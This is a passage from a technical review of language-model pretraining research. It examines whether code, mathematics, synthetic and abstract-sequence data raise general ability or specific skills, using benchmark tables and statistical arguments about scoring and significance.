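In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues compared which experts their models use. They had the models answer questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and counted how often the router chose each expert. They measured the difference between models with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if two models use each expert in the same proportion and grows as the proportions differ.

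On programming questions, the model trained without code used its experts very differently from the model trained on everything. On mathematics questions, removing mathematics from the training data changed which experts the model used, and removing code also changed this somewhat. Removing the structured texts led to smaller changes, spread over more experts.

These could be the task-specific routes from the causal diagrams, with code training one set of experts and mathematics another. But we can't tell how much of the divergence comes from the data without comparing two models trained on identical data with different random seeds. Their experts might also diverge, since expert 12 won't necessarily have the same role in both models.

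The models were also writing their own answers during the measurement. A model that never trained on standalone code will write different programs, and its routing may differ only because the tokens differ. Every token also passes through the attention layers and one shared expert. A general ability could depend mostly on those parts, and the routing analysis would miss it.

Switching experts off would be more informative. If turning off the experts most affected by code lowered programming scores but left mathematics scores unchanged, that would be good evidence that the model handles the two separately. A proportionality test would still be needed, because a task-specific route is a claim about how data affects scores, not about where in the network a skill is located.

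### Code without comments or meaningful names

Researchers can also alter the code in the training data to find out which parts of it help. Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage...*, trained small models from scratch on about 200 million tokens of either a single programming language or ordinary text. The main test, Formal Logic Deduction, asks a model to decide whether a set of facts proves a statement, disproves it or leaves it unknown.

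Models trained on Python got 34% right, compared with 14% for a model trained on Wikipedia and 0% for models trained on the web corpora FineWeb and C4. Uchiyama and colleagues then modified the Python code, keeping it grammatically correct, and trained new models on each version.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original Python | 34 |
| Without comments | 23 |
| Without comments, with names shuffled among positions | 0 |
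| Without comments, with names replaced by random strings | 0 |

They conclude that models learn more than grammar from code, because shuffling the names breaks the connections between parts of a program and also removes the benefit. If they are right, code on its own would teach something useful for logic, contrary to Zhao and colleagues.

But the test has three possible answers, so random guessing gives about 33%, and the models trained on Python did no better than that. They beat the others because they answered with one of the three allowed words, while the model trained on FineWeb tended to repeat phrases from the instructions. A model trained on HTML, which describes web pages and contains little logic, also got 33%. Uchiyama and colleagues acknowledge that answer format affected the scores, and they report that the advantage of code reversed when they trained the models further on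 the logic task.

The modified versions therefore mostly show what a very small model needs to copy an answer format from a few examples. Comments seem to help, which makes sense because they contain most of the ordinary English in a program. The experiment provides little evidence about whether code improves reasoning.

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger series of 3,331 experiments on models that could already do the tasks. They further trained pretrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 programming questions with answers. Some versions of the data had missing spaces, meaningless variable names, misleading comments or an invented programming language. Others replaced the code with pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), a flowchart or a numbered list of steps in English.

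Changing the code's structure generally hurt performance more than changing names and comments, especially in mathematics and programming. Outside code generation, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code. This supports the idea that a model can learn from how a procedure is organized, even without a program that runs. Code with nonsensical comments also worked surprisingly well.

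The numbered lists generally gave the worst results, even though they kept every step in the right order and explained it in plain English. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that explanations made mixed code and text useful. A possible reply is that the lists describe what a program does, whereas a good worked solution also explains why each step is needed.

The evidence that code helped at all is also weaker than it looks. Waheed and colleagues compared four versions of each model: the original, one trained on code, one trained on ordinary instructions and one trained on both. A version trained on code was the best on 64% of the language and knowledge tasks, but chance would give about 50%, since two of the four versions were trained on code. The figure for mathematics and code understanding was 86%, which is much more convincing. These results come from further training on short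 questions and answers, so the effects in pretraining could differ.

### What better mathematics data does to other tests

Developers of large mathematics datasets often include benchmarks outside mathematics in their experiments. In *Nemotron-CC-Math*, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) compared their dataset with older ones by continuing the training of a model with 8 billion parameters. Mathematics made up 30% of the data in every run, and only its source changed. The table shows how many points higher the model scored with their dataset after 300 billion tokens.

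| Benchmark | Compared with OpenWebMath | Compared with FineMath-3+ |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | +10.0 | +9.6 |
| GSM8K | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| HumanEval | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| MBPP | +3.9 | −1.4 |
| MMLU | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | +4.3 | −0.3 |

Compared with OpenWebMath, the new dataset improved scores on every benchmark. But OpenWebMath has only 14.7 billion tokens, so filling 30% of the training data with it meant repeating it about six times, while the new dataset was large enough to use without repetition. Compared with FineMath-3+, which needed fewer than three repetitions, the new dataset greatly improved scores on difficult mathematics but barely improved them on general knowledge.

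Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute the programming gains to code inside the mathematics data. Older datasets often lost or damaged code when converting web pages to text, while theirs preserved it. About 4% of its documents contain marked code snippets. If they're right, a small amount of code mixed with text improved programming directly, and mathematics itself may not have transferred at all. Their largest reported programming gain, 14.3 points over FineMath-3+ on MBPP+, is doubtful because FineMath-3+ did slightly better on MBPP, the less strict version of the same benchmark.

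Two other projects found that training on mixed code and text is particularly useful for mathematics. In *MegaMath*, replacing raw code with short blocks of explanation, formulas and code raised the score from 18.8% to 22.5% when models solved problems in words, and from 19.5% to 28.1% when they solved them in Python. *MathCoder2* (2024) paired reasoning steps with code that carries them out. These pairs made up 14% of the training tokens but accounted for 22% to 66% of the improvement on five mathematics benchmarks.

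Both results suggest that explanations make code more useful. However, language models wrote the mixed documents for mathematics, and *MegaMath* kept only blocks whose code ran correctly. The documents therefore differ from ordinary code in subject and quality, as well as in containing explanations. The benchmarks are also almost all mathematical, so they can't show transfer to other subjects.

*Data Mixing Agent* (2025) reports mathematics results on a wider range of tests. In one experiment, researchers continued training a general model on mathematics, either in a simple way or with a mixture chosen by the RegMix method to balance mathematics against general text.

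| Training | Average on mathematics (%) | Average on general benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9 | 52.8 |
| Simple continued training | 32.8 | 41.4 |
| Balanced mixture | 27.6 | 53.2 |

With simple continued training, the model lost much of its general ability, and its HellaSwag score fell from 64.5% to 37.0%. The balanced mixture avoided almost all of this loss, so the lack of general text probably caused it. But the general average rose by only 0.4 points, while mathematics rose by almost 19. Learning mathematics apparently didn't make this model noticeably better at everyday scenes, science questions or logic.

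### Improving code and mathematics in the same model

In perhaps the most useful comparison, *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) used a larger language model to rewrite one dataset of Python programs and another of mathematics. The rewritten programs had clearer names, better algorithms and no missing parts, but remained standalone code. The rewritten mathematics had more complete context and clearer step-by-step solutions.

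For each subject, they trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 50 billion more tokens, once with the original data and once with the rewritten data. Code made up 16% of the tokens in the code experiments, and mathematics about 5% in the mathematics experiments. The code comparison here starts from programs that had already passed basic quality filters. The table shows the change in points after rewriting.

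| Benchmark | Rewritten mathematics | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +12.4 | +1.1 |
| MATH | +7.6 | not reported |
| HumanEval | +1.2 | +14.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | +2.5 | −0.8 |
| MMLU | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| TriviaQA | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| HellaSwag | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenBookQA | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| XWinograd (pronouns) | −0.1 | +1.0 |

Better mathematics data improved mathematical performance and better code data improved programming, but almost nothing else changed. Even the gain of 2.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, is uncertain, because earlier in training the difference had ranged from 5.2 points in favor of the original mathematics data to 4.1 points in favor of the rewritten version.

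These results also allow an informal version of VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test, without loadings. If rewriting the mathematics and rewriting the code both acted only through general ability, the ratio of the effect on GSM8K to the effect on HumanEval should be the same for each. It was about 10 for rewritten mathematics and about 0.08 for rewritten code. The small effects could easily be noise, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But even if each small effect were 5 points, the ratios would still differ, at about 2.5 and 0.3.

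It's hard to explain this pattern with one ability, and displacement can't explain it because the amounts of code and mathematics stayed the same within each comparison. The rewriting caused at least one scoring problem. When Fujii and colleagues standardized the style of the code, MBPP scores fell by about 10 points because models changed the function names the tests expected, so the researchers excluded that benchmark. Such a mismatch can't account for the gains on both GSM8K and HumanEval, though the rewritten data may have suited the style of those tests.

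Fujii and colleagues' experiment is less informative about pretraining from scratch. Llama 3.1 had already trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, and the rewritten mathematics amounted to only about 2.4 billion. A small amount of new data late in training might improve a particular skill with little chance of changing a general one. Zhao and colleagues trained their models from scratch, where a broad effect had more opportunity to appear, but they changed the amount of several kinds of data at once. An experiment that separated domains as Zhao and colleagues did, and kept proportions fixed as Fujii and colleagues did, would be a much better test of whether worked reasoning transfers.

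## Whether synthetic data raises ability or fits the tests

When Fujii and colleagues had a model rewrite programs and mathematics, each dataset mostly helped with its own subject. Developers also use synthetic data to get more out of web text of every kind, and the resulting models often score higher on many benchmarks at once. Those scores could reflect a rise in general ability. They could also be higher because synthetic text often looks like a test, with questions followed by short answers, and because the model that writes it (the teacher) may already be able to answer many of the test questions.

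The experiments cover three kinds of synthetic data:

- Rewritten web text keeps the content of a human document but changes its wording or form, for example by turning an article into questions and answers.
- Exercises and explanations start from a topic or a short passage, and the teacher supplies most of the text, often including steps of reasoning.
- Abstract sequences, such as strings of matching brackets, come from a simple program and contain no words.

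The main views predict different results for each kind.

| Kind of data | One general ability | A few broad abilities | Separate skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web text | All scores rise in proportion to their loadings | Tests of knowledge rise together | Tests that resemble the new form rise |
| Exercises and explanations | The same proportions | Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning rise as two groups | Tests with similar subjects and question types rise |
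| Abstract sequences | The same proportions | Tests that share an ability, such as using earlier context, rise together | Little changes, unless a test needs the practiced operation |

Training on rewritten text or exercises could produce broad gains in task-specific ways, by giving the model practice with question formats or by passing on the teacher model's knowledge. Neither can explain gains from training on abstract sequences, which contain no facts or test-like questions.

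### Practice with the form of the tests

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining. For the same amount of computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

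The researchers then trained every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing on MMLU and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems before testing on GSM8K. After this training, the newer models no longer had a significant lead. The older models had improved much more, some of them from scores at about the level of random guessing.

The clearest evidence about format comes from HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. Researchers usually score both by the cloze method, in which the model never sees a list of options. Its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models showed no sign of an advantage under this method. They did better than the older models when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options with letters and asked for a letter,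 as MMLU does. The questions were the same, so the newer models probably didn't know more science and were just better at answering multiple-choice questions.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because models trained on 600,000 worked problems learn arithmetic as well as the form of an answer. This training may have given the older models a real skill that the newer ones already had.

Uneven practice with test formats can also hide a general factor. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) found in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that model rankings agree more across benchmarks when every model first gets the same practice. The added agreement could still come from shared budgets, but uneven practice evidently accounts for some of the original disagreement.

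Later experiments suggest that skill can transfer between answer formats, but that training only on multiple choice, the least demanding format, teaches little else. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) tested models on the same questions in four formats. Training on multiple choice mainly raised multiple-choice accuracy. It barely changed how consistently the models could answer a question in all four formats, while training on several formats improved this a lot. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), researchers wrote training problems on the same subjects with different kinds of answer. Models trained only on multiple choice did poorly on nearly all benchmarks. Models trained to produce a mathematical object, such as an equation, also improved on multiple-choice and numerical tests.

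Developers now add such practice deliberately. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia generated pretraining questions from the training portions of many public benchmarks, to capture their "task structure, domain, difficulty, and answer format". It did not use the test questions. An experiment in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) suggests that a strong model gains little from more of this practice. Adding synthetic multiple-choice questions raised MMLU from 77.2% to 77.5%. The largest reported gain was on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where the score rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, equivalent to one more correct answer.

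### Rewriting the same documents

Rewritten text allows a fairly clean comparison, because the underlying documents can stay the same. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model on only 0.8 billion tokens of web text, a tenth of the ideal amount for a model that size. Repeating the text soon stopped helping. Adding versions of the documents rewritten by a model with about a billion parameters raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 46.8% to 50.3%.

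Some of the new versions restated the content in different words. Others reformatted it as questions and answers, comparisons or chains of reasoning. The table shows how many points the model lost or gained when the researchers left out one kind.

| Benchmark | Without rephrasing | Without reformatting |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| SciQ (science) | −2.7 | −4.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | −5.4 | −4.7 |
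| ARC-Easy | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| SIQA (social situations) | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| PIQA | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| HellaSwag | −3.5 | −0.4 |
| WinoGrande | +0.8 | +0.7 |

Yu and Xiong conclude that reformatting mainly helps with knowledge and commonsense, and that rephrasing mainly helps with language understanding, as measured by HellaSwag. The table mostly supports them, but leaving out rephrasing lowered the ARC-Challenge score even more than the HellaSwag score. The ARC-Challenge scores are all multiples of 1/299, so that test probably had 299 questions. The drop would then be 16 questions, which could be chance. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so its drop is much less likely to be chance.

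The loss on CommonsenseQA is about a third of the loss on HellaSwag in one column and about 11 times as large in the other. If both losses reflected a single ability, the two ratios would be equal. The exact ratios are uncertain because the HellaSwag loss without reformatting is close to zero.

A comparison with new human text supports the same conclusion. At 1.1 billion parameters, a model trained on 2.2 billion tokens of web text plus rewritten versions had almost the same average benchmark score as one trained entirely on fresh web text (55.8% and 55.6%). But it scored 5.2 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 3.4 points lower on HellaSwag. At 2 billion parameters, the differences were +5.6 and −2.6 points.

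Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared many more forms of rewriting in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half from original educational web pages and half from rewritten versions of such pages. The table shows the average score over 12 benchmarks.

| Form of the rewritten half | Average score |
|---|---|
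| None (original pages only) | 11.8 |
| Textbook-style passages | 11.8 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.1 |
| Tutorials | 14.3 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 14.8 |
| Word problems with solutions | 15.3 |

Paraphrasing helped somewhat, and turning pages into lessons or exercises helped about twice as much. (These scores can't be plain accuracies, because the HellaSwag scores behind them are below 10, and guessing would give 25%.)

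The models in this comparison never saw lettered options, so practice in choosing letters can't explain the gains, but the data's resemblance to the tests still might. A table followed by a question about it closely resembles an item in SQuAD, a test that asks questions about a passage. With a better teacher, the tables raised the SQuAD score by 18.7 points compared with DCLM, a strong web corpus. That gain alone adds about 1.6 points to the average, on which the table version of the finished dataset leads DCLM by 3.4 points. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the rewritten formats did worse than DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing data quality with "benchmark-format alignment".

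In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of such a gain carefully chosen human text can provide. They trained four Portuguese models on 46 billion tokens each. The model trained on ordinary web text scored 25.6% on ARC-Challenge, and the one trained on educational web text scored 32.8%. Replacing half of the educational text with synthetic text raised the score only to 34.4%, even though the researchers had included many multiple-choice questions in the synthetic text because benchmarks often use them.

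### What the teacher contributes

In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, larger teachers mostly didn't produce better data. They should have if rewritten text helps because the teacher adds its own knowledge. The table shows the average scores of two student models trained on word problems from Gemma 3 teachers of different sizes.

| Teacher's parameters | Student with 1.2 billion | Student with 6.2 billion |
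|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| 1 billion | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| 4 billion | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| 12 billion | 14.7 | 17.1 |
| 27 billion | 14.8 | 16.7 |

The teacher model has to be good enough to do the rewriting, but increasing its size beyond about a billion parameters made little difference. A 27-billion-parameter model surely stores far more facts than a 1-billion-parameter one, so knowledge from the teacher can't explain much of the gain.

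The quality of the solutions doesn't seem to matter much either. Only 68% of the word problems from the best teacher, SmolLM2, had complete solutions, compared with 100% of those from Qwen 3, whose data was less useful. Qwen 3 repeated itself much more. In a larger sample, 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began in exactly the same way.

Yu and Xiong tested the teacher's influence differently, by rewarding it for staying faithful to the source. With this reward, 96% of its reformatted texts were faithful. Without it, only 55% were, and the student's average score fell from 50.3% to 48.5%. The teacher's additions evidently did more harm than good. But the teacher was small and often added made-up facts, and a stronger one might add true and useful ones.

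They also rewarded the teacher for writing text that helped a model learn FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions. FLAN doesn't overlap with the benchmark questions, but this reward may have steered the teacher toward similar tasks. Without it, the student kept about two thirds of its gain over repetition, so such steering explains at most about a third of the gain.

### A model trained only on synthetic text

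SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens, goes much further than rewriting. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how SYNTH's developers turned about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into questions with answers and traces of reasoning, then added arithmetic, editing, creative writing and multiple-choice exercises. They trained a model with 600 million parameters only on SYNTH. For comparison, they trained two identical models with the same amount of computation on human text, one on the English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs.

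The models trained on human text couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the researchers trained them on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones. The researchers conclude that familiarity with the format doesn't fully explain its lead.

The multiple-choice result is weak evidence for that conclusion. The SYNTH model averaged about 42%, so the other two must have averaged about 25% or 26%, roughly the level of guessing. On MMLU, they scored 24.0% and 25.6%, even though their practice questions came from MMLU's training material. Models scoring this low probably either haven't learned the multiple-choice format or can't yet connect it with the knowledge they gained in training. Practice questions made up about 0.2% of these two models'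 training, while the SYNTH model was trained on answering questions throughout.

The SYNTH model's lead on open-ended tests is more convincing, because those tests don't involve choosing a lettered option. But the model was trained on far more examples of direct answers. Its training material was also more concentrated, since its developers expanded each source passage about a hundredfold, while the Wikipedia model was trained on about 17 passes through all of English Wikipedia.

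Niklaus and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained models on SYNTH. It scored 10.0, compared with 11.8 for educational web pages and 13.8 for DCLM. Their training was shorter and their benchmarks were different, but they also used cloze scoring, which doesn't let a model write out its reasoning before it answers. In each evaluation, models did better when their training text resembled the test, as the format explanation predicts.

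The SYNTH researchers also retrained their model without the reasoning traces, keeping the questions, answers and number of tokens the same. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, falling from 42.2% to 41.8%, while open-ended accuracy fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. If the traces had raised a general ability, they should have improved multiple-choice accuracy too, unless reasoning helps little on those tests.

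The loss on open-ended tasks was also concentrated in two tests. The score fell by 9.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and by 10.0 on NuclearQA, which tests knowledge of nuclear energy. If the average covers the eight open-ended tasks in the main evaluation, these two account for all of the loss. Recall of facts barely changed, and the score on ConflictQA rose by 3.9 points. The traces contain explicit marks of certainty and doubt, which may be what helped with TruthfulQA.

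### Sequences with no facts and no questions

Abstract sequences are the best test of whether synthetic data can do more than prepare a model for benchmarks. *Procedural Pretraining* shows that their effects on small models can be very specific. When training began with an exercise in removing duplicates from a list, later accuracy at sorting numbers rose from 83% to 94%, but accuracy at adding numbers with their digits reversed fell from 76% to 45%. Starting instead with a cellular automaton, in which a fixed rule updates a row of cells, lowered sorting accuracy to 77% and raised addition accuracy to 91%.

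The gains were much broader when the models then trained on ordinary data. After about 2 million tokens of abstract sequences, a model needed 55% as much web text, or 67% as much code, to reach the same loss. For mathematics, it needed 86% as much data after about 10 million abstract tokens. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters benefited, and the gains carried over to tests such as HellaSwag and ARC-Easy.

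In the experiments with small models, shuffling the tokens within each sequence removed the benefit, so the benefit came from the structure of the sequences and not from the extra training steps.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether such gains hold in larger models. They started training with interleaved brackets, as in "( [ ) ]", where the model must remember which brackets are still open. Across four data mixtures, this raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. A control trained on ordinary text for the same number of steps gained almost nothing.

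The gain didn't fade with longer training. After 100 billion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter models still led by 1.6 points on C4 and 1.2 on the Marin mixture. On Marin, the head start saved at least 21 billion tokens of training. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less, about 0.6 points on average. On the OLMo3 mixture, there was no gain at 1 or 3 billion parameters.

They tried other sequences too. The table shows the average effects in points for the 3-billion-parameter models.

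| Starting data | Reading | Science | Commonsense | Final word of a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved brackets | +1.1 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| Brackets with matching markers | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Cellular automata | +0.8 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Removing duplicates | −6.2 | −6.2 | −5.2 | −11.2 |

These effects come close to passing the version of VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test that doesn't need loadings. In every row, the effect on predicting the final word is 1.8 to 2.2 times the effect on commonsense, even though one kind of data did great harm and the other three helped a little. The effects on reading also stay roughly in proportion. A single ability behind all four categories would produce this pattern, but the gains are small and the ratios for science vary more.

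A less interesting explanation is that the starting data put the models ahead of or behind their normal training schedule. A model 21 billion tokens ahead should be better at everything that improves with training. Comparing these effects with those of training longer on the same text would test this. If both had the same proportions across skills, the sequences would have made learning faster without changing what the models learned.

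Yamaguchi and colleagues propose a narrower explanation, that the useful sequences teach a model to find a specific item earlier in its input. Brackets and cellular automata require this, but removing duplicates requires only a record of what has already appeared. In all 12 combinations of model size and mixture, the models trained on brackets were better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text. Their most consistent gains were on HellaSwag and two other tests that depend on a preceding passage.

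That fits the idea of a few broad abilities quite well. It also explains why grammar didn't reliably improve, since the evidence needed to answer a BLiMP question lies within a single sentence. The brackets didn't help equally with everything. In one long run, the bracket model's benchmark average was 1.6 points higher than the ordinary model's, but its BLiMP score was 15.5 points lower.

The result for removing duplicates conflicts with *Procedural Pretraining*, where the same task was among the most useful for language and code. The results may differ because Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion tokens of abstract sequences, at least 50 times as many as *Procedural Pretraining*. A small amount of such training may prepare a model to learn, but this much may teach it patterns that it later has to unlearn.

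### Controls that separate the explanations

For synthetic data in natural language, one experiment could distinguish between most of the explanations. Researchers would train models on the same documents in three forms: the originals, paraphrases in ordinary prose, and questions and answers with the same content. They would repeat this with a small and a large teacher model. Every model would get the same amount of practice with the tests beforehand, and each question would be asked in three ways: with lettered options, in cloze form, and as an open question.

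| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Practice with formats | The question-and-answer model loses its lead once every model has practiced |
| The teacher's knowledge | The lead grows with a larger teacher and includes facts missing from the documents |
| Better learning from the documents | The lead survives in every format, but only on questions that the documents answer |
| A broader ability | The lead survives and extends to unrelated subjects |

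*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a dataset that would suit the practice stage. Its developers believed that small models struggle with multiple choice mainly because of the format, so they generated questions only from documents their model had already seen in pretraining. Such practice adds few new facts, so an improvement would mostly reflect better use of existing knowledge.

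The experimenter would also have to check that the practice worked. An easy way is to include multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt. If a model still guesses on those, it hasn't learned the format, and its scores on harder questions are weak evidence of what it knows. This check would have been useful for the models trained on human text in the SYNTH comparison.

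## Whether uneven gains come from the scoring or the size of the models

Benchmarks can misrepresent a model's ability in ways other than question format. Someone who believes in one general ability can accept most of the uneven results so far and still attribute the unevenness to how the experiments were done. Equal gains in ability may produce unequal gains in score, single training runs are noisy, and the models in most ablations may be too small to apply what they learned from one kind of data to another kind of task.

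### Equal steps in ability, unequal steps in score

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), shows how scoring alone can make gains uneven. Suppose every benchmark has a slope *α* of 1 and a better data mixture raises a model's capability *C* from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
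| Nearly solved | −4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | 1% | 1 |
| Easy | 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% | 1 |
| Hard | 4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 | 164% | 1 |

The easy benchmark gained about eight times as many points as the hard one, but the hard one's relative gain was more than three times as large. Although the model's ability improved by the same amount on both, a researcher who reports points might conclude that the data mostly helps with easy tasks, while one who reports relative gains might conclude that it mostly helps with hard tasks.

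Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. In memory experiments, the probability of a correct answer matters only for what it reveals about an underlying process, so Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that researchers must specify how the probability relates to the process before they compare effects. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometer drive, where the same 10 km/h increase saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h but only about 14 minutes when going from 60 to 70 km/h.

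This defense can explain any two gains from a change in data, whatever their sizes, because some pair of rising curves will convert both into the same increase in ability. To make a real prediction, the defender has to estimate the curves from other models first.

Log-odds are a sensible starting point, but they need a correction for guessing. If the hard benchmark in the table were multiple choice with four options, guessing would raise its scores to 26.3% and 28.6%, and its log-odds would rise by 0.11 instead of 1. Many ablations use models that score this close to guessing.

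Tests that a program either passes or fails can hide progress. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of data, at 14 sizes up to a billion parameters. The smallest models' programming scores were practically useless for predicting which data would be best for programming at a billion parameters. When they instead measured the probability that the small models gave to the correct program, about 80% of the predictions were right. So a model that scores zero on HumanEval may still have learned something about programming.

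### What no change of scale can explain

If one ability determines the scores on two benchmarks, and neither score falls as ability rises, then changing the training mixture can't raise one score and lower the other, except through noise. Suppose a model trained on mixture B scores higher on the first benchmark than one trained on mixture A. The B model must be more able, so it can't score lower on the second. Neither score has to rise at a steady rate, so the same gain in ability can raise one a lot and the other hardly at all.

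*State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* (Titz, 2025) proves the same point for personality questionnaires. The requirement is stricter with several mixtures, which must all come in the same order on every benchmark, apart from ties. A high correlation doesn't guarantee this. In Titz's example, moving one point lowers the correlation between two items only from 0.96 to 0.89, but a single dimension can't produce the new order.

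An effect on one benchmark and none on another is much weaker evidence, as *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* notes about psychological tests. The second score may be on a flat part of its curve, where a change in ability barely changes the score. Such a result contradicts a one-factor model in which scores rise linearly with ability, but not necessarily one in which they follow a curve.

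The rule about opposite directions has one exception, which concerns averages over repeated runs. A mixture that sometimes produces very good models and sometimes very bad ones could average higher on a hard benchmark and lower on an easy one. But the runs would have to differ enormously, and Magnusson and colleagues found a standard deviation of at most about 2 points at a billion parameters.

The scores in *Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) show that a change of scale can explain some results but not others. The table compares two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on a uniform mixture of the candidate datasets and the other on a heuristic mixture.

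| Benchmark | Uniform (%) | Heuristic (%) | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 18.2 | 24.9 | +6.7 | +0.40 |
| MBPP | 18.5 | 24.3 | +5.8 | +0.34 |
| GSM8K | 12.5 | 18.2 | +5.7 | +0.44 |
| MATH | 6.7 | 10.2 | +3.4 | +0.45 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.3 | 69.6 | −1.8 | −0.09 |
| PIQA | 73.2 | 71.8 | −1.4 | −0.07 |
| HellaSwag | 54.3 | 53.7 | −0.6 | −0.02 |
| WinoGrande | 55.7 | 55.3 | −0.4 | −0.02 |
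| SIQA | 40.5 | 40.3 | −0.2 | −0.01 |

HumanEval scores rose by twice as many points as MATH scores. The four gains are nearly equal in log-odds, so the scoring could explain most of the difference between them, but not the losses on the other five benchmarks.

Those losses are small but probably not all noise. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three runs of a similar-sized model that differed only in the data for the last 10% of training. Their averages on these five benchmarks were within 0.4 points, while the average here fell by 0.9. Runs that differed from the start would vary somewhat more. Li and colleagues also ranked both mixtures against 96 others, and on these benchmarks the uniform mixture came 9th and the heuristic one 94th.

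### Nine mixtures at two sizes

*The Magic Correlations* covers more benchmarks and two model sizes. The researchers, mostly at Google, trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures, combining three sources of web text with three sets of proportions. They tested the models on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks, before and after training them to follow instructions. The benchmarks cover commonsense, science, inference (whether one sentence follows from another) and semantic understanding (for example, whether two questions mean the same thing).

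The table extends the earlier correlations between the share of code and scores at 1 billion parameters to more benchmarks. It also adds approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated here with the standard formula for nine independent observations.

| Benchmark | Correlation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, according to the text | −0.94 | −0.99 to −0.73 |
| HellaSwag, according to a caption | −0.80 | −0.96 to −0.29 |
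| PIQA | −0.77 | −0.95 to −0.22 |
| MNLI (inference) | −0.68 | −0.93 to −0.03 |
| QNLI (inference) | −0.53 | −0.88 to 0.21 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.24 | −0.50 to 0.78 |
| RTE (inference) | 0.25 | −0.50 to 0.78 |
| BoolQ | 0.35 | −0.41 to 0.82 |
| SIQA | 0.51 | −0.23 to 0.88 |

The paper gives two figures for HellaSwag because its caption lists −0.94 for the smaller model. With either figure, the decline is hard to dismiss as chance. All four positive correlations are consistent with no effect, or even a moderate decline.

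A correlation *r* across *n* mixtures is significant at the 5% level if

|*r*| √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

exceeds a critical value. For nine mixtures this value is about 2.36, which is where the earlier threshold of 0.67 comes from. The real evidence is a little weaker than nine independent points would provide, since the share of code takes only three values and the mixtures share sources of web text.

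With 20 benchmarks at two model sizes, about two of the 40 correlations should pass this threshold by chance even if code had no effect. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 20 benchmarks, this raises the threshold to about 0.87. The correlations for PIQA and MNLI fall below that, and the one for HellaSwag reaches it only with the figure given in the text.

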